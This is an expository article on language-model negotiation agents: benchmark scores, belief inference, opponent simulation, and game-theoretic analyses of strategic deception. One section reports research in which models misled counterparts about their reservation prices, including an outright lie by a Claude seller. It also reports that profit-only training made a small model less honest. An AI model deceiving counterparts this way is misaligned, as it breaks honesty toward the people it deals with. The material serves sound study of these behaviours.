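The main score is the share of the zone of possible agreement that a model wins, counting zero when it fails to close a feasible deal. Buying the espresso machine for €700, when the zone runs from €600 to €900, would score 0.67. These are some of the results, all for models that were available by spring 2026:

| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Share of surplus won | Error in stated beliefs |
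|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.69 | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 0.66 | 0.229 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 0.64 | 0.271 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 0.60 | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 0.247 |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% of the remaining distance each time | 99.9% | 0.39 | none stated |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 | 0.251 |

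Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of the feasible deals, and they almost never agreed to a price when no deal made sense. An owner can therefore learn very little from the deal rate. Doubao closed more deals than any other model and won about half of the surplus.

Twelve of the thirteen models scored between 0.52 and 0.69. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, which scored 0.19 and loses even to a rule with no intelligence. A newer model isn't always the better bargainer, since Claude Opus 4.7 won slightly less than its predecessor.

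*E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which 18 models run a simulated online business, shows the same pattern. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it concluded with honest suppliers, but the share of the bargaining range that each model kept varied from 0.60 for Kimi K2.6 to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.7, which led this time.

Small differences in share add up over many purchases. In a version of TERMS-Bench with 192 business purchases, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best fixed rule earned $48,776. Claude missed 29% of the possible profit, compared with 50% for the rule and 80% for GPT-4o-mini.

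Zhang and colleagues sorted the models into five bargaining styles, such as anchoring high and holding, or anchoring high and then conceding. No model changed style from one version of the program to another. If an agent rehearses against a rented copy of its counterpart's model, what it learns about the model's style should therefore carry over to a real negotiation, at least if the principal's instructions don't override that style.

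### Beliefs that do not improve

For every frontier model, the average error in its stated beliefs about the seller stayed flat or grew over ten rounds, whereas a Bayesian buyer's error should shrink. This average combines errors about the seller's reservation price, urgency and stance, and stance contributed the most.

Selection may explain part of this. Negotiations that close early drop out of the averages for later rounds, and the counterparts still bargaining by then may be harder to read. A model's stated belief may also differ from the one behind its offers, since the model has to state a belief in each round but doesn't have to bid according to it.

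Accurate beliefs were only weakly associated with good prices. Across all 13 models, the correlation between error and surplus was about −0.3. Grok 4.20 had the smallest error but finished ninth in surplus, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest error and finished fifth.

All 13 models earned less when a counterpart's messages hinted at its stance. Candid counterparts set prices in the same way as Taciturn ones, and Expressive counterparts in the same way as Strategic ones, but only the Candid and Expressive counterparts give hints. An agent that understood the hints would earn more from these two, and one that ignored them would earn the same. The loss ranged from 0.009 of the surplus for GPT-5.4 to 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20, and for nine models it was too large to attribute to chance.

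Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to overreaction. They say models concede too much to a friendly counterpart and bargain erratically against a pushy one. This explanation only loosely fits the MIT competition, where warm agents closed more deals but earned less in those deals.

The finding also weakens in more realistic conditions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with eleven of the models and 831 real products, using price histories from Amazon. The penalty for informative messages shrank for all eleven, by a median of 0.040, a large drop given that the largest original penalty was 0.063. The seller's tone may influence a model less when the model has information about a product's usual price.

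Most models had also done slightly worse against counterparts whose prices depend on their private type than against those that mainly react, although the difference was too small to establish for any single model. With real products, this gap widened for ten of the eleven models. Inferring the type matters more there because the zone of possible agreement is only about a tenth as wide relative to the range of allowed prices.

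### Not knowing and not acting

A model can lose surplus because it misjudges the counterpart, because the evidence is too thin for anyone to judge, or because it bids badly even when it knows the facts. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They first calculated a reference policy by working backwards from the last round. It is optimal for this program and its rules, and makes no claim to be the best way to bargain with people. Then they ran the models under three conditions. In the base condition the model made its own inferences. In the second it received the exact Bayesian belief in every round, and in the third it received the counterpart's true type. If $\bar U$ is average profit, the gap to the reference policy splits into three parts:

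$$\bar U_{\text{ref}} - \bar U_{\text{base}} = \underbrace{(\bar U_{\text{belief}} - \bar U_{\text{base}})}_{\text{inference}} + \underbrace{(\bar U_{\text{type}} - \bar U_{\text{belief}})}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{(\bar U_{\text{ref}} - \bar U_{\text{type}})}_{\text{control}}$$

The parts always add up to 100% of the gap, but one of them can be negative.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
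|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example that knowing a counterpart's position and acting on that knowledge are separate skills. Even when it was told the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance, it recovered almost none of the lost profit, and the correct belief made it do slightly worse.

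Claude Opus 4.7 closed only 1% of the gap with a correct set of probabilities, but it could act on the true type once it knew it. In that condition, shown in the next column, it closed the whole gap and beat the reference policy, which is possible because Zhang and colleagues calculated the reference with rounded values.

One possible reason is that knowing the probabilities is worth much less than knowing the facts. For the café's grinder, knowing the seller's limit was worth €16 more than holding exactly the right belief about it, and reasoning can't make up that difference. If Opus 4.7's own belief was already good enough to pick a sensible offer, the exactly right one would have changed little.

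The other reason is that the model may handle probabilities badly, for example by considering only the most likely type. Zhang and colleagues' uncertainty term combines both effects. Separating them would require comparing the model with a perfect negotiator that holds the same belief, and the three conditions alone don't provide that comparison.

The best fix depends on which reason is right. If vague beliefs are the bottleneck, the agent needs better probes, but none of the benchmark's main measures tests whether a model chooses offers to learn from the replies. If the bottleneck is turning beliefs into bids, the agent could use a short program to compute the best offer. However, Opus 4.7's success when given the true type may not be typical. In a separate test that exposed hidden information about the environment, frontier models closed only a limited part of the gap.

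### Three rounds where theory needs one

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had language models bargain with each other and compared the results with theory. The buyer knows how much demand there is for a product, while the seller knows only how likely each level of demand is. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's policy is a best response at every point in the talks, given its beliefs, and each side updates those beliefs from the moves by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. A seller can learn about demand by designing its offers well, because a buyer that expects to sell a lot values a large order more than a buyer that doesn't. In equilibrium, the two sides need 1.25 rounds on average.

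Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations. Their instructions included the payoff formulas, the odds and the cost of delay, but not how to update a belief or which contract to offer. The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the negotiations and created 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, before subtracting the cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, and the delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the surplus.

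The size of that loss depends on the charge for delay. If each round of delay took 10% off a deal's remaining value, a contract signed in round three would be worth 81% of the same contract signed in round one. Two software agents can get through three rounds in seconds, so a real firm would lose far less. Liang and Xu treat the charge as a stress test.

The flagship models took more rounds than the weakest tier (3.25 against 2.75) but also created more value (98.9% of the maximum against 91.0%), so the extra rounds aren't simply a sign of poor inference. Liang and Xu think the stronger models search by making proposals and learning from refusals, while the weaker ones settle for a rough first offer. The weakest tier accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagships.

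A model's capability didn't determine whether it got the larger share of the surplus. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship, though highly capable, kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to models from other companies. An agent that has identified its counterpart's model can therefore make a useful first guess about how hard to press before it sees any offers.

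Instructions matter too. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the patience set by each agent's prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where Claude agents traded books on behalf of employees, reruns with other models and instructions showed that the choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The two results are compatible because patience in Liang and Xu's game is a number that both agents know and that directly affects their payoffs, whereas most instructions only describe how to bargain.

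Anthropic also found that its agents' biggest handicap was their limited knowledge of their own principals. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent can lose more by misjudging what its own side wants than by misreading the counterpart.

### Against business students

In 2025 human negotiators still looked clearly better at reading their counterparts. *LLM Rationalis?* compared them with four language models and reported that people inferred the opponent's position and adjusted, while the models opened at one end of the zone of possible agreement and stuck to fixed points regardless of their bargaining power. It also found that better models did not improve on this, but the results from 2026 contradict that finding.

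*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) set OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 against students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus in 68 talks about the price of a property and 46.2% in 40 talks about a job contract with several terms, and the students took the rest. The students' lead in the contract talks could easily be due to chance. They had received coaching on such contracts just before.

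In the property negotiations, GPT-5 was always the buyer and the students were the sellers. If the case favoured buyers, part of GPT-5's advantage came from its role. Zhu and colleagues assigned roles at random in the job negotiations.

A contract with several terms is the better test of reading a counterpart, because the two sides can create more surplus only if they discover what each cares about. Zhu and colleagues measured this by having pairs of the same kind, two students or two copies of a model, negotiate a job offer. They also tested each model with a two-part aid. One part makes the model keep track of the talks and infer the other side's preferences, and the other makes it plan each round. The figures below are shares of the largest possible joint surplus:

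| Pair | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 0.874 | not applicable |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.924 | 0.941 |
| Grok 3 | 0.854 | 0.962 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

The aid raised the weaker models' scores by about 0.1 and GPT-5's score by almost nothing. GPT-5 already seems to do what the aid prescribes. Because the aid combines inference with planning, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from reading the other side better.

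The aid also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating with contract terms from 80% to 57%, perhaps because the extra notes gave it more to keep track of. Such errors matter because an agent gains little from knowing what a package is worth to the other side if it can't work out what the package is worth to its own. Even without the aid, GPT-4.1 calculated correctly only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5.2 made no errors.

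In contests between different models, they won slightly larger shares when they lied more than their opponents, which suggests that models often treat what they are told as true.

In a newer comparison, researchers ran 15,000 negotiations among five leading models to find out which one does best and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The comparison has been published only in outline, and Yale's announcement of 5 December names neither the models nor the winner.

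### Rehearsing each move against a simulated opponent

Without added help, models often don't get better at dealing with the same counterpart over repeated encounters. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash haggled 20 times in a row with all earlier transcripts in view. For most combinations of bargaining instructions, the results of the last five negotiations were about the same as those of the first five. The buyers in *E-Commerce Bench* seem to have got worse. For 16 of the 18 models, repeat purchases of one item from one honest supplier cost more than they would have if the same prices had come in random order.

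Liu and colleagues' remedy adapts Brown's fictitious play to free text. Brown's method counts an opponent's past moves, but free-text messages rarely repeat, so a second language model reads the earlier transcripts, summarises how the opponent bargains, and plays the opponent's part. When the opponent's reply is uncertain, this model is instructed to assume the one that favours the agent, so that the agent tries new approaches.

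Before each move, the agent comes up with five strategies and writes one message for each. It then plays out the rest of the negotiation five times against the simulated opponent and sends the message that led to the best result. Liu and colleagues prove that the simulation's errors add up over the opponent's remaining turns rather than multiply, so small errors at each turn worsen the agent's result only moderately.

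Liu and colleagues tested the method on an item that cost the seller 43 and was worth 63 to the buyer, leaving 20 to share. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the average improvement over the same model without any aid. Liu and colleagues state no unit, but the figures are probably percentage points of the 20 available to share.

| Model and role | Longer thinking | Best of five by the model's own score | Best of five by simulation |
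|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | no thinking mode | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | no thinking mode | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Simulation came first in every row, though its lead was often within the margin of error. The relevant comparison is the middle column, where the agent also chose among five candidates but had no model of the opponent. The opponent model added almost nothing for Qwen3 as a seller, but it accounted for most of the improvement for Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as buyers.

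Variety among the candidate messages mattered just as much, because simulating an opponent can't help an agent choose between five versions of the same offer. When Qwen3, as a buyer, wrote five messages one after another without first thinking of five strategies, and then simulated them, its gain fell from 10.0 to 1.6.

All three models are from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, gained the least. The method also needs transcripts of past dealings with the counterpart for its simulation. A café that buys one espresso machine has none, although it could create some by rehearsing with a rented copy of the dealer's model.

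### Training a model to predict its opponent

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a way to train the skill of inference directly. The agent first guesses the counterpart's private information from the moves so far, then chooses its own move based on that guess.

During training, the method rewards a guess about the opponent for predicting the opponent's next move, because real negotiations seldom reveal whether the guess was true. Suppose the café's agent guesses that the dealer's limit is €800, and the dealer then drops its price to €780. The guess ruled out that price, so it earns a lower reward than a guess of €600 would have. Copies of one model play each other, and the training alternates between improving the guesses and improving the moves, because each depends on the other.

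In a bargaining game and in Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards, the trained agent outperformed prompted agents and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without a separate belief step. Its guesses became more accurate during training. Interfering with the guesses also affected how well the agent played, so it was using them. In TERMS-Bench, that link between guesses and play seemed weak.

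The method handles uncertainty by having the agent draw one guess at random from its belief and plan with that. This turns a set of probabilities into a single supposed fact, the kind of input Claude Opus 4.7 handled well. Treating the guess as certain is wasteful. If the café's agent drew one of the five possible limits for the grinder at random and bid exactly that, it would earn €20 on average, €4 less than by bidding €60 or €70 every time. Training can reduce the waste, because the planning step learns from its results how much weight to give a guess.

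However, an agent can predict a counterpart's next move correctly and still be wrong about its limit. A dealer with a limit of €800 and a patient dealer with a limit of €600 may make the same next move, so guessing either one earns the agent the same reward. An agent that has only practised against copies of itself may also misread a counterpart that runs on a different model.

Models can also learn to bargain well without a separate belief step. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a small Qwen3 model learned to sell to several buyers by trial and error, with its results as the reward. Its share of the surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.77, and it stopped selling below cost, which it had done in 7.5% of cases.

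The seller's knowledge of the buyers improved much less than its profits did. It made its deal with the top buyer 71% of the time, up from 56%, and approached 2.4 buyers on average, up from 2.0. The rest of the profit gain presumably came from holding out for better prices, which requires very little knowledge of the particular buyer.

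## What changes when the counterpart knows it is being studied?

The pricing methods described earlier assumed that a buyer accepts any price below what the item is worth to it, and the game-playing programs didn't react to being watched. A counterpart that knows it is dealing with a learner has another reason to refuse an offer, because refusing now can get it a better price later.

### Turning down a good price

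A buyer values a case of coffee at €80, and a seller offers it for €60. The seller will have another case tomorrow. If the buyer accepts, it reveals that it can pay more, and tomorrow's price is €80. If it refuses, tomorrow's price is €40.

The buyer can accept and earn €20 today, or refuse and earn €40 tomorrow. If it values a euro tomorrow at $\delta$ euros today, it does better by refusing when $40\delta > 20$, that is, when a euro tomorrow is worth more than 50 cents today. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The name comes from Soviet planning, where a factory that beat its target got a higher one the next year, so managers held output back.

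The effect can turn a good probe into a bad one. Say half of all buyers value a case at €80 and half at €40, and the seller cares equally about both days. If the seller doesn't try to learn anything, it averages €80 over the two days, either by charging €40 and always selling or by charging €80 and selling half the time. If it opens at €60 and buyers reply truthfully, it averages €30 on the first day and €60 on the second, €10 more in total. But if the €80 buyers also refuse the €60 offer, it sells nothing on the first day and charges €40 on the second, for a total of €40.

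The seller can still learn if its first price is low enough. An €80 buyer accepts a price $p$ today when $80 - p \ge 40\delta$, so the seller can ask for up to $80 - 40\delta$. It then earns an average of $100 - 20\delta$ over the two days, which is $20(1-\delta)$ more than it would earn without learning. The gain is €10 when $\delta$ is one half and €2 when it is 0.9. An €80 buyer that cares equally about both days rejects any price above €40. The other buyers also accept €40, so the seller learns nothing.

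The café has the same problem with its plan for buying ten grinders, which was to open at €60, then bid lower after each acceptance and higher after each refusal. A seller with a limit of €40 that replies truthfully sells one grinder at €60, one at €50 and eight at €40, for a total surplus of €30. If it knows the plan, it can refuse €60 and €70 and then sell eight grinders at €80, for a surplus of €320. The café's gain falls from €570 to €160. Against this seller, the café would do better to bid €60 every time, regardless of the replies. The seller would then have no reason to refuse, and the café would gain €400.

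### What a seller can learn from a patient buyer

Amin and colleagues studied this problem in online advertising. Many ad auctions have only one bidder, so the seller's minimum price is effectively a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The same advertiser may come back thousands of times a day.

The usual measure of regret is misleading when the buyer answers strategically. Suppose an advertiser values a slot at €80 but refuses every price above €1. A learning seller soon charges €1, and its regret is small because €1 was the best price given the replies it received. A better learning algorithm would give the advertiser this bargain sooner. Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer.

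The result depends on how patient the buyer is. Let $\gamma_t$ be the weight the buyer gives to round $t$, and add up the weights over all $T$ rounds to get the buyer's horizon, $T_\gamma$. For any pricing algorithm, there is some buyer for which

$$\text{Regret} \ge \tfrac{1}{12}\,T_\gamma$$

measured in sales at the highest possible price. If the buyer weights all rounds equally, $T_\gamma = T$, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds and never averages out. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, $T_\gamma$ stays below 20 however long the game lasts.

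The proof treats the whole series of sales as one sale. A patient buyer who values the good at €80 can copy the replies of a buyer who values it at €30, and so get the same prices. The buyer in effect chooses once which value to report, so the seller can do no better than in a single take-it-or-leave-it sale. The seller can still learn the buyer's values by posting random prices, because the buyer has no reason to lie when its replies don't affect later prices. But once the seller uses what it has learned to set prices, a patient buyer changes its replies and cancels the advantage.

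A simple algorithm works with an impatient buyer. The seller starts at the highest price, cuts it by a small fixed percentage after each refusal, and never raises it. The buyer gains little by refusing, since accepting never leads to a higher price and each refusal lowers it only slightly. For 10,000 rounds, the recommended cut is about 1%. If the highest price is €100 and the buyer values the item at €80 with a horizon of 20, the paper's bounds imply that the buyer starts accepting by round 42, at a price of at least €66. For a million rounds, the cut is about 0.1% and the price ends up at €78 or more.

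When the buyer's value changes from round to round, the seller alternates between testing a list of prices and charging the one that earned the most. A buyer that lies during the tests has to turn down good deals and benefits only afterwards, so longer tests make the estimates more accurate and also increase what the buyer loses by lying. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) presents an improvement on the simple algorithm for buyers whose value is fixed, again by making a buyer lose out when it refuses a price below its true value.

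Advertisers are often impatient because an advertisement for a film is nearly worthless long after the release. A café that buys beans every week is more patient, and a software agent that trades every few seconds would hardly discount the next trade at all. The pessimistic result is therefore more relevant in fast markets with regular counterparts.

### Acting on somebody else's preferences

The patient advertiser gets its low price by behaving like a buyer with a lower value. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes the general form of this tactic. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a policy, and a follower sees it and responds. To choose well, the leader needs to know the follower's preferences, which it can learn by trying policies and watching the responses. The follower can mislead the leader by always responding as if it had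 different preferences.

The table below has the same structure as an example in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020). A coffee roaster is the leader and a café is the follower. The roaster commits to charging full price on a randomly chosen share $x$ of orders and discounting the rest. The café must order before it knows which price it will get.

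| | Café orders | Café buys elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | Roaster €10, café €0 | Roaster €0, café €2 |
| Discount | Roaster €0, café €10 | Roaster €0, café €2 |

If the roaster charges full price on a share $x$ of orders, the café gains an average of €$10(1-x)$ by ordering and €2 by buying elsewhere. A truthful café therefore orders as long as $x$ is at most 0.8. Once the roaster learns this, it charges full price on 80% of orders and averages €8, which leaves the café with €2.

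Now the café behaves as if buying elsewhere were worth €9, so it orders only when the roaster charges full price on 10% of orders or fewer. The roaster settles on 10%, which gives it an average of €1 and the café an average of €9. The deception costs the café money at first. If the roaster tries $x = 0.5$, for example, the café has to give up an average gain of €5 and take €2 elsewhere.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can steer a learning leader to any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself against the most harmful responses. The follower does this by responding harmfully to policies that the leader might otherwise prefer. The roaster's maximin payoff is zero because the café can always buy elsewhere, so the roaster has no protection. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*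 (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) shows that a follower can also compute its best lie efficiently in games with several moves in sequence.

This kind of deception is hard to detect because the follower's responses are consistent. Afriat's test, which checks for contradictions in a buyer's choices, would catch a café that lies inconsistently. But a café that always acts as if its outside option were worth €9 passes, just as one that really has that option would.

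A leader that expects imitation can reduce the damage. In an example from Gan and colleagues, a ranger divides patrols between two areas. Some poachers especially value area 1, and others value both areas equally. The ranger's best plan is to spend three quarters of the time in area 1 against the first kind and half against the second, so the first kind poses as the second. The ranger can counter this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against anyone who acts like the second kind. Real poachers of that kind then prefer area 2, so an impostor has to attack there too, where it loses on average. This raises the ranger's average payoff from 0 to about 0.25. In general, even approximating the best plan of this sort is computationally hard.

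Being deceived can occasionally help the leader. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with a leader, a follower that pretends to prefer mutual cooperation persuades the leader to cooperate, and both do better than if they had betrayed each other. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) describes a case in which the follower's manipulation partly cancels an error in the leader's estimation method.

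### Setting up an expectation and breaking it

A counterpart can also behave one way while the agent is learning and another way afterwards, like a pool shark who loses a few games before playing for money. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) analyses this behaviour against learners that count past moves, as Brown's fictitious play does. It defines the deception bonus as the deceiver's payoff minus the most it could earn by announcing a fixed mix of moves and sticking to it.

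In one game, the deceiver picks *a* or *b*, winning a point if the learner picks the other letter and losing a point if both pick the same one. The learner can also sit out for a tiny reward. If the deceiver announces that it will mix the two letters at random, it earns nothing. If it alternates between *b* and *a*, it soon wins a point every second round, because the learner bets on whichever letter has been played more often, which is always the one just played. When both have been played equally often, the learner sits out.

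*Optimism as a Vulnerability (2026)* describes a similar tactic, in which a leader rewards a follower well for choosing one option, then changes its own behaviour once the follower's estimate of that option's value has risen. A supplier can do this to a buyer that ranks suppliers by their average past price, by offering low introductory prices and raising them once its ranking has improved.

Ahmadi and colleagues show that there is no deception bonus when one of the learner's moves is best whatever the other side does. The learner will make that move whatever it believes about the other side, so a false belief can't make it lose money. The value of information is zero for the same reason.

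### Talk that costs nothing

A dealer can also state that its limit is €800. Economists call such a statement cheap talk if the dealer gives up nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the amount of information cheap talk can carry depends on how closely the two sides' interests align.

Suppose the dealer knows how many cups an hour the café will need to make, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. After hearing from the dealer, the café will order a machine of the size it thinks it needs. The dealer wants to sell it one that makes 10 cups an hour more than it really needs. If the café believed exact figures, the dealer would add 10 to each one, so the café can't trust them.

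A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose "small" means a need below 30 cups and "large" means a need above 30. The café then orders for the middle of the range, 15 or 65 cups. If the need is 30, the dealer wants to sell a 40-cup machine, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The dealer therefore prefers the café to hear "small" for any smaller need and "large" for any larger one, so it has no reason to lie. If the dealer wanted to oversell by 25 cups or more, even this rough distinction would not be credible.

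Every dealer haggling with the café wants it to believe that the dealer's limit, the lowest price the dealer will accept, is high, whatever it really is. A careful buyer therefore learns almost nothing from a stated limit, unless believing it would end the talks. If the café can pay at most €900 and believes a dealer's claim that its limit is €1,200, the dealer loses the sale. Only a dealer that can't sell for €900 anyway has a reason to make that claim.

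A signal is more convincing when sending it hurts a liar more than an honest party. If the café makes a final offer of €750, a dealer that won't sell below €800 loses nothing by refusing, while one that would accept €600 gives up a €150 profit. The second dealer still gains on average by bluffing if there is more than a 60% chance that the café will return with €850, which would earn the dealer €250. A refusal is therefore better evidence of a high minimum price when the café has a reputation for not coming back.

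Evidence that the café can check, such as a written offer from another customer, is better still. A lack of such evidence can also be informative. If dealers can show a machine's service record, those with good records will, so the café can suspect a dealer that shows none.

### How honest are language models about their limits?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested whether language models mislead each other in this way. Two copies of a model bargained over a cheap item, such as a bag of rice. For up to six rounds, both sent a message and a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price reached the seller's. In some negotiations, one side knew both reservation prices, while the other knew its own and only a range for its counterpart's.

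GPT-5.2 was then shown both limits and scored each conversation for honesty and credulity on scales from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and 2 means withholding information without misleading. A credulity score of 2 means weighing claims critically, and 3 means tending to trust them. The table averages the two conditions in which only one side knew both limits.

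| Model | Honesty of the informed side | Credulity of the other side | Surplus won by the less informed side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.2 | 2.6 | 61% |

The typical informed agent misled its counterpart without quite lying. The study doesn't count false statements directly, and the share of outright lies depends heavily on who judges. In a sample of 640 negotiations, GPT-5.2 gave the lowest honesty score to 3% of sellers, GLM 5.2 to 13%, and Claude Fable 5 to 25%. One of the researchers scored 20 negotiations by hand and was stricter than all three. In one clear case of lying, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold it at that price.

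Informed agents generally did not get a good price by misleading the other side. With all five models, the less informed side won more than half of the surplus, although standard theory predicts that the better-informed side will win more. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the opening offers. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit opened near the most favourable end of the possible range, and about two thirds of these offers went beyond what the other side could accept. Informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more.

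Trusting its counterpart's messages didn't hurt the less informed side much either. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations and left only the prices, the less informed buyer's advantage shrank by about half, even though the seller's messages had been misleading. Removing the messages made no clear difference for less informed sellers.

These comparisons don't show whether lying improves a negotiator's result, because they don't match negotiations that include a lie with otherwise identical ones that don't. In the contests between different models described earlier, the models that lied more than their opponents won slightly larger shares.

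Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus, and it became tougher and less honest. One trained seller pushed the average price above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on the average deal. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal also fell by 28 percentage points. A trained buyer relied more on messages, and its price advantage almost disappeared when it could no longer send them. The reward included no term for deception, so a principal that trains an agent only on profit may unintentionally get a dishonest one.

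### Reading replies that may be meant to mislead

An opponent model therefore has to include the counterpart's reasons to mislead. A seller that expects to sell the café ten grinders might refuse almost every early offer, even profitable ones, so the café would learn almost nothing from its refusal of a €55 bid. The café would learn more from an acceptance, which would show that the seller's limit is low and suggest that the seller isn't thinking about later sales.

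The café's agent should estimate the seller's limit together with what the seller hopes to gain later. It can give more weight to replies in a one-off deal, where the seller has no later price to influence, but even there a refusal may be a bluff to get a better offer in the next round of the same negotiation.

### What a probe gives away

Each probe also reveals something about the agent to the counterpart. A serious bid of €620 shows that the café can pay at least €620, and a question about Friday delivery suggests that it is in a hurry. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes a leader that reveals information about its payoffs by adapting to its customers. A follower that at first knows nothing about those payoffs opens accounts under false identities, pretends to have different preferences in each, and studies the policy that the leader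 designs for each one. The number of accounts it needs to find its best lie grows only moderately with the size of the game. A roaster that tailors its offers to every new customer could reveal its margins in this way.

A counterpart that can detect probes can also corrupt the results. Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026), in *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, study a learner that makes small random changes to its action and keeps those that seem to help. Its opponent receives an imperfect signal of each change and adjusts its own action to match. If $u$ is the learner's profit, $x_1$ its own action and $x_2$ the opponent's, the effect that the learner measures is, in the simplest case, about

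$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_1} + c\,\Gamma\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x_2}$$

where $c$ is how strongly the opponent reacts and $\Gamma$ is how closely its signal tracks the change. The first term is what the learner wants to know, and the second is the distortion.

A café might test the price of its coffee by randomly varying it by 10 cents. On its own, a 10-cent rise costs the café €2 a day, but the café gains €3 a day whenever the café next door raises its price by the same amount. If the neighbour copies every test, the café measures a gain of €1 and concludes that it should charge more, which benefits the neighbour. If the neighbour copies only half of the tests, the café measures a loss of 50 cents, a quarter of the true loss. Smaller tests don't remove the distortion. Tang and colleagues suggest breaking the link between the tests and a rival's response, for example by changing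 the timing or adding independent noise.

Hiding one's interests by a fixed rule can backfire as well. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) describes a chess-like game in which each player scores by guessing where the other's king is. Among the hand-written agents, those that moved their king out of sight held their opponents to lower scores. But the toughest opponent for an agent trained by reinforcement learning was one that moved its king at random. Murphy suspects that the trained agent had learned to exploit the other agents' predictable hiding. Similarly, if the café always opens at 70% of its limit, a dealer that knows the rule can work out from a bid of €630 that the café can pay €900.

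## How does knowledge of a policy turn into profit?

An agent that knows its counterpart's policy can compute a best response to it. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the counterpart played rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With one point at stake in each round, the agent's options compare as follows:

| The agent always plays | Wins | Loses | Average per round |
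|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and mixing in other moves would lower the average payoff. Real programs also have habits that an opponent can learn. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2008) describes a program that beat the top entrants from a rock-paper-scissors competition without knowing their strategies in advance.

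If the counterpart notices the run of paper and switches to scissors, the agent loses a point every round. Each such loss cancels the average profit from four earlier rounds, so always playing paper is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 80% sure that the counterpart has kept its old habit.

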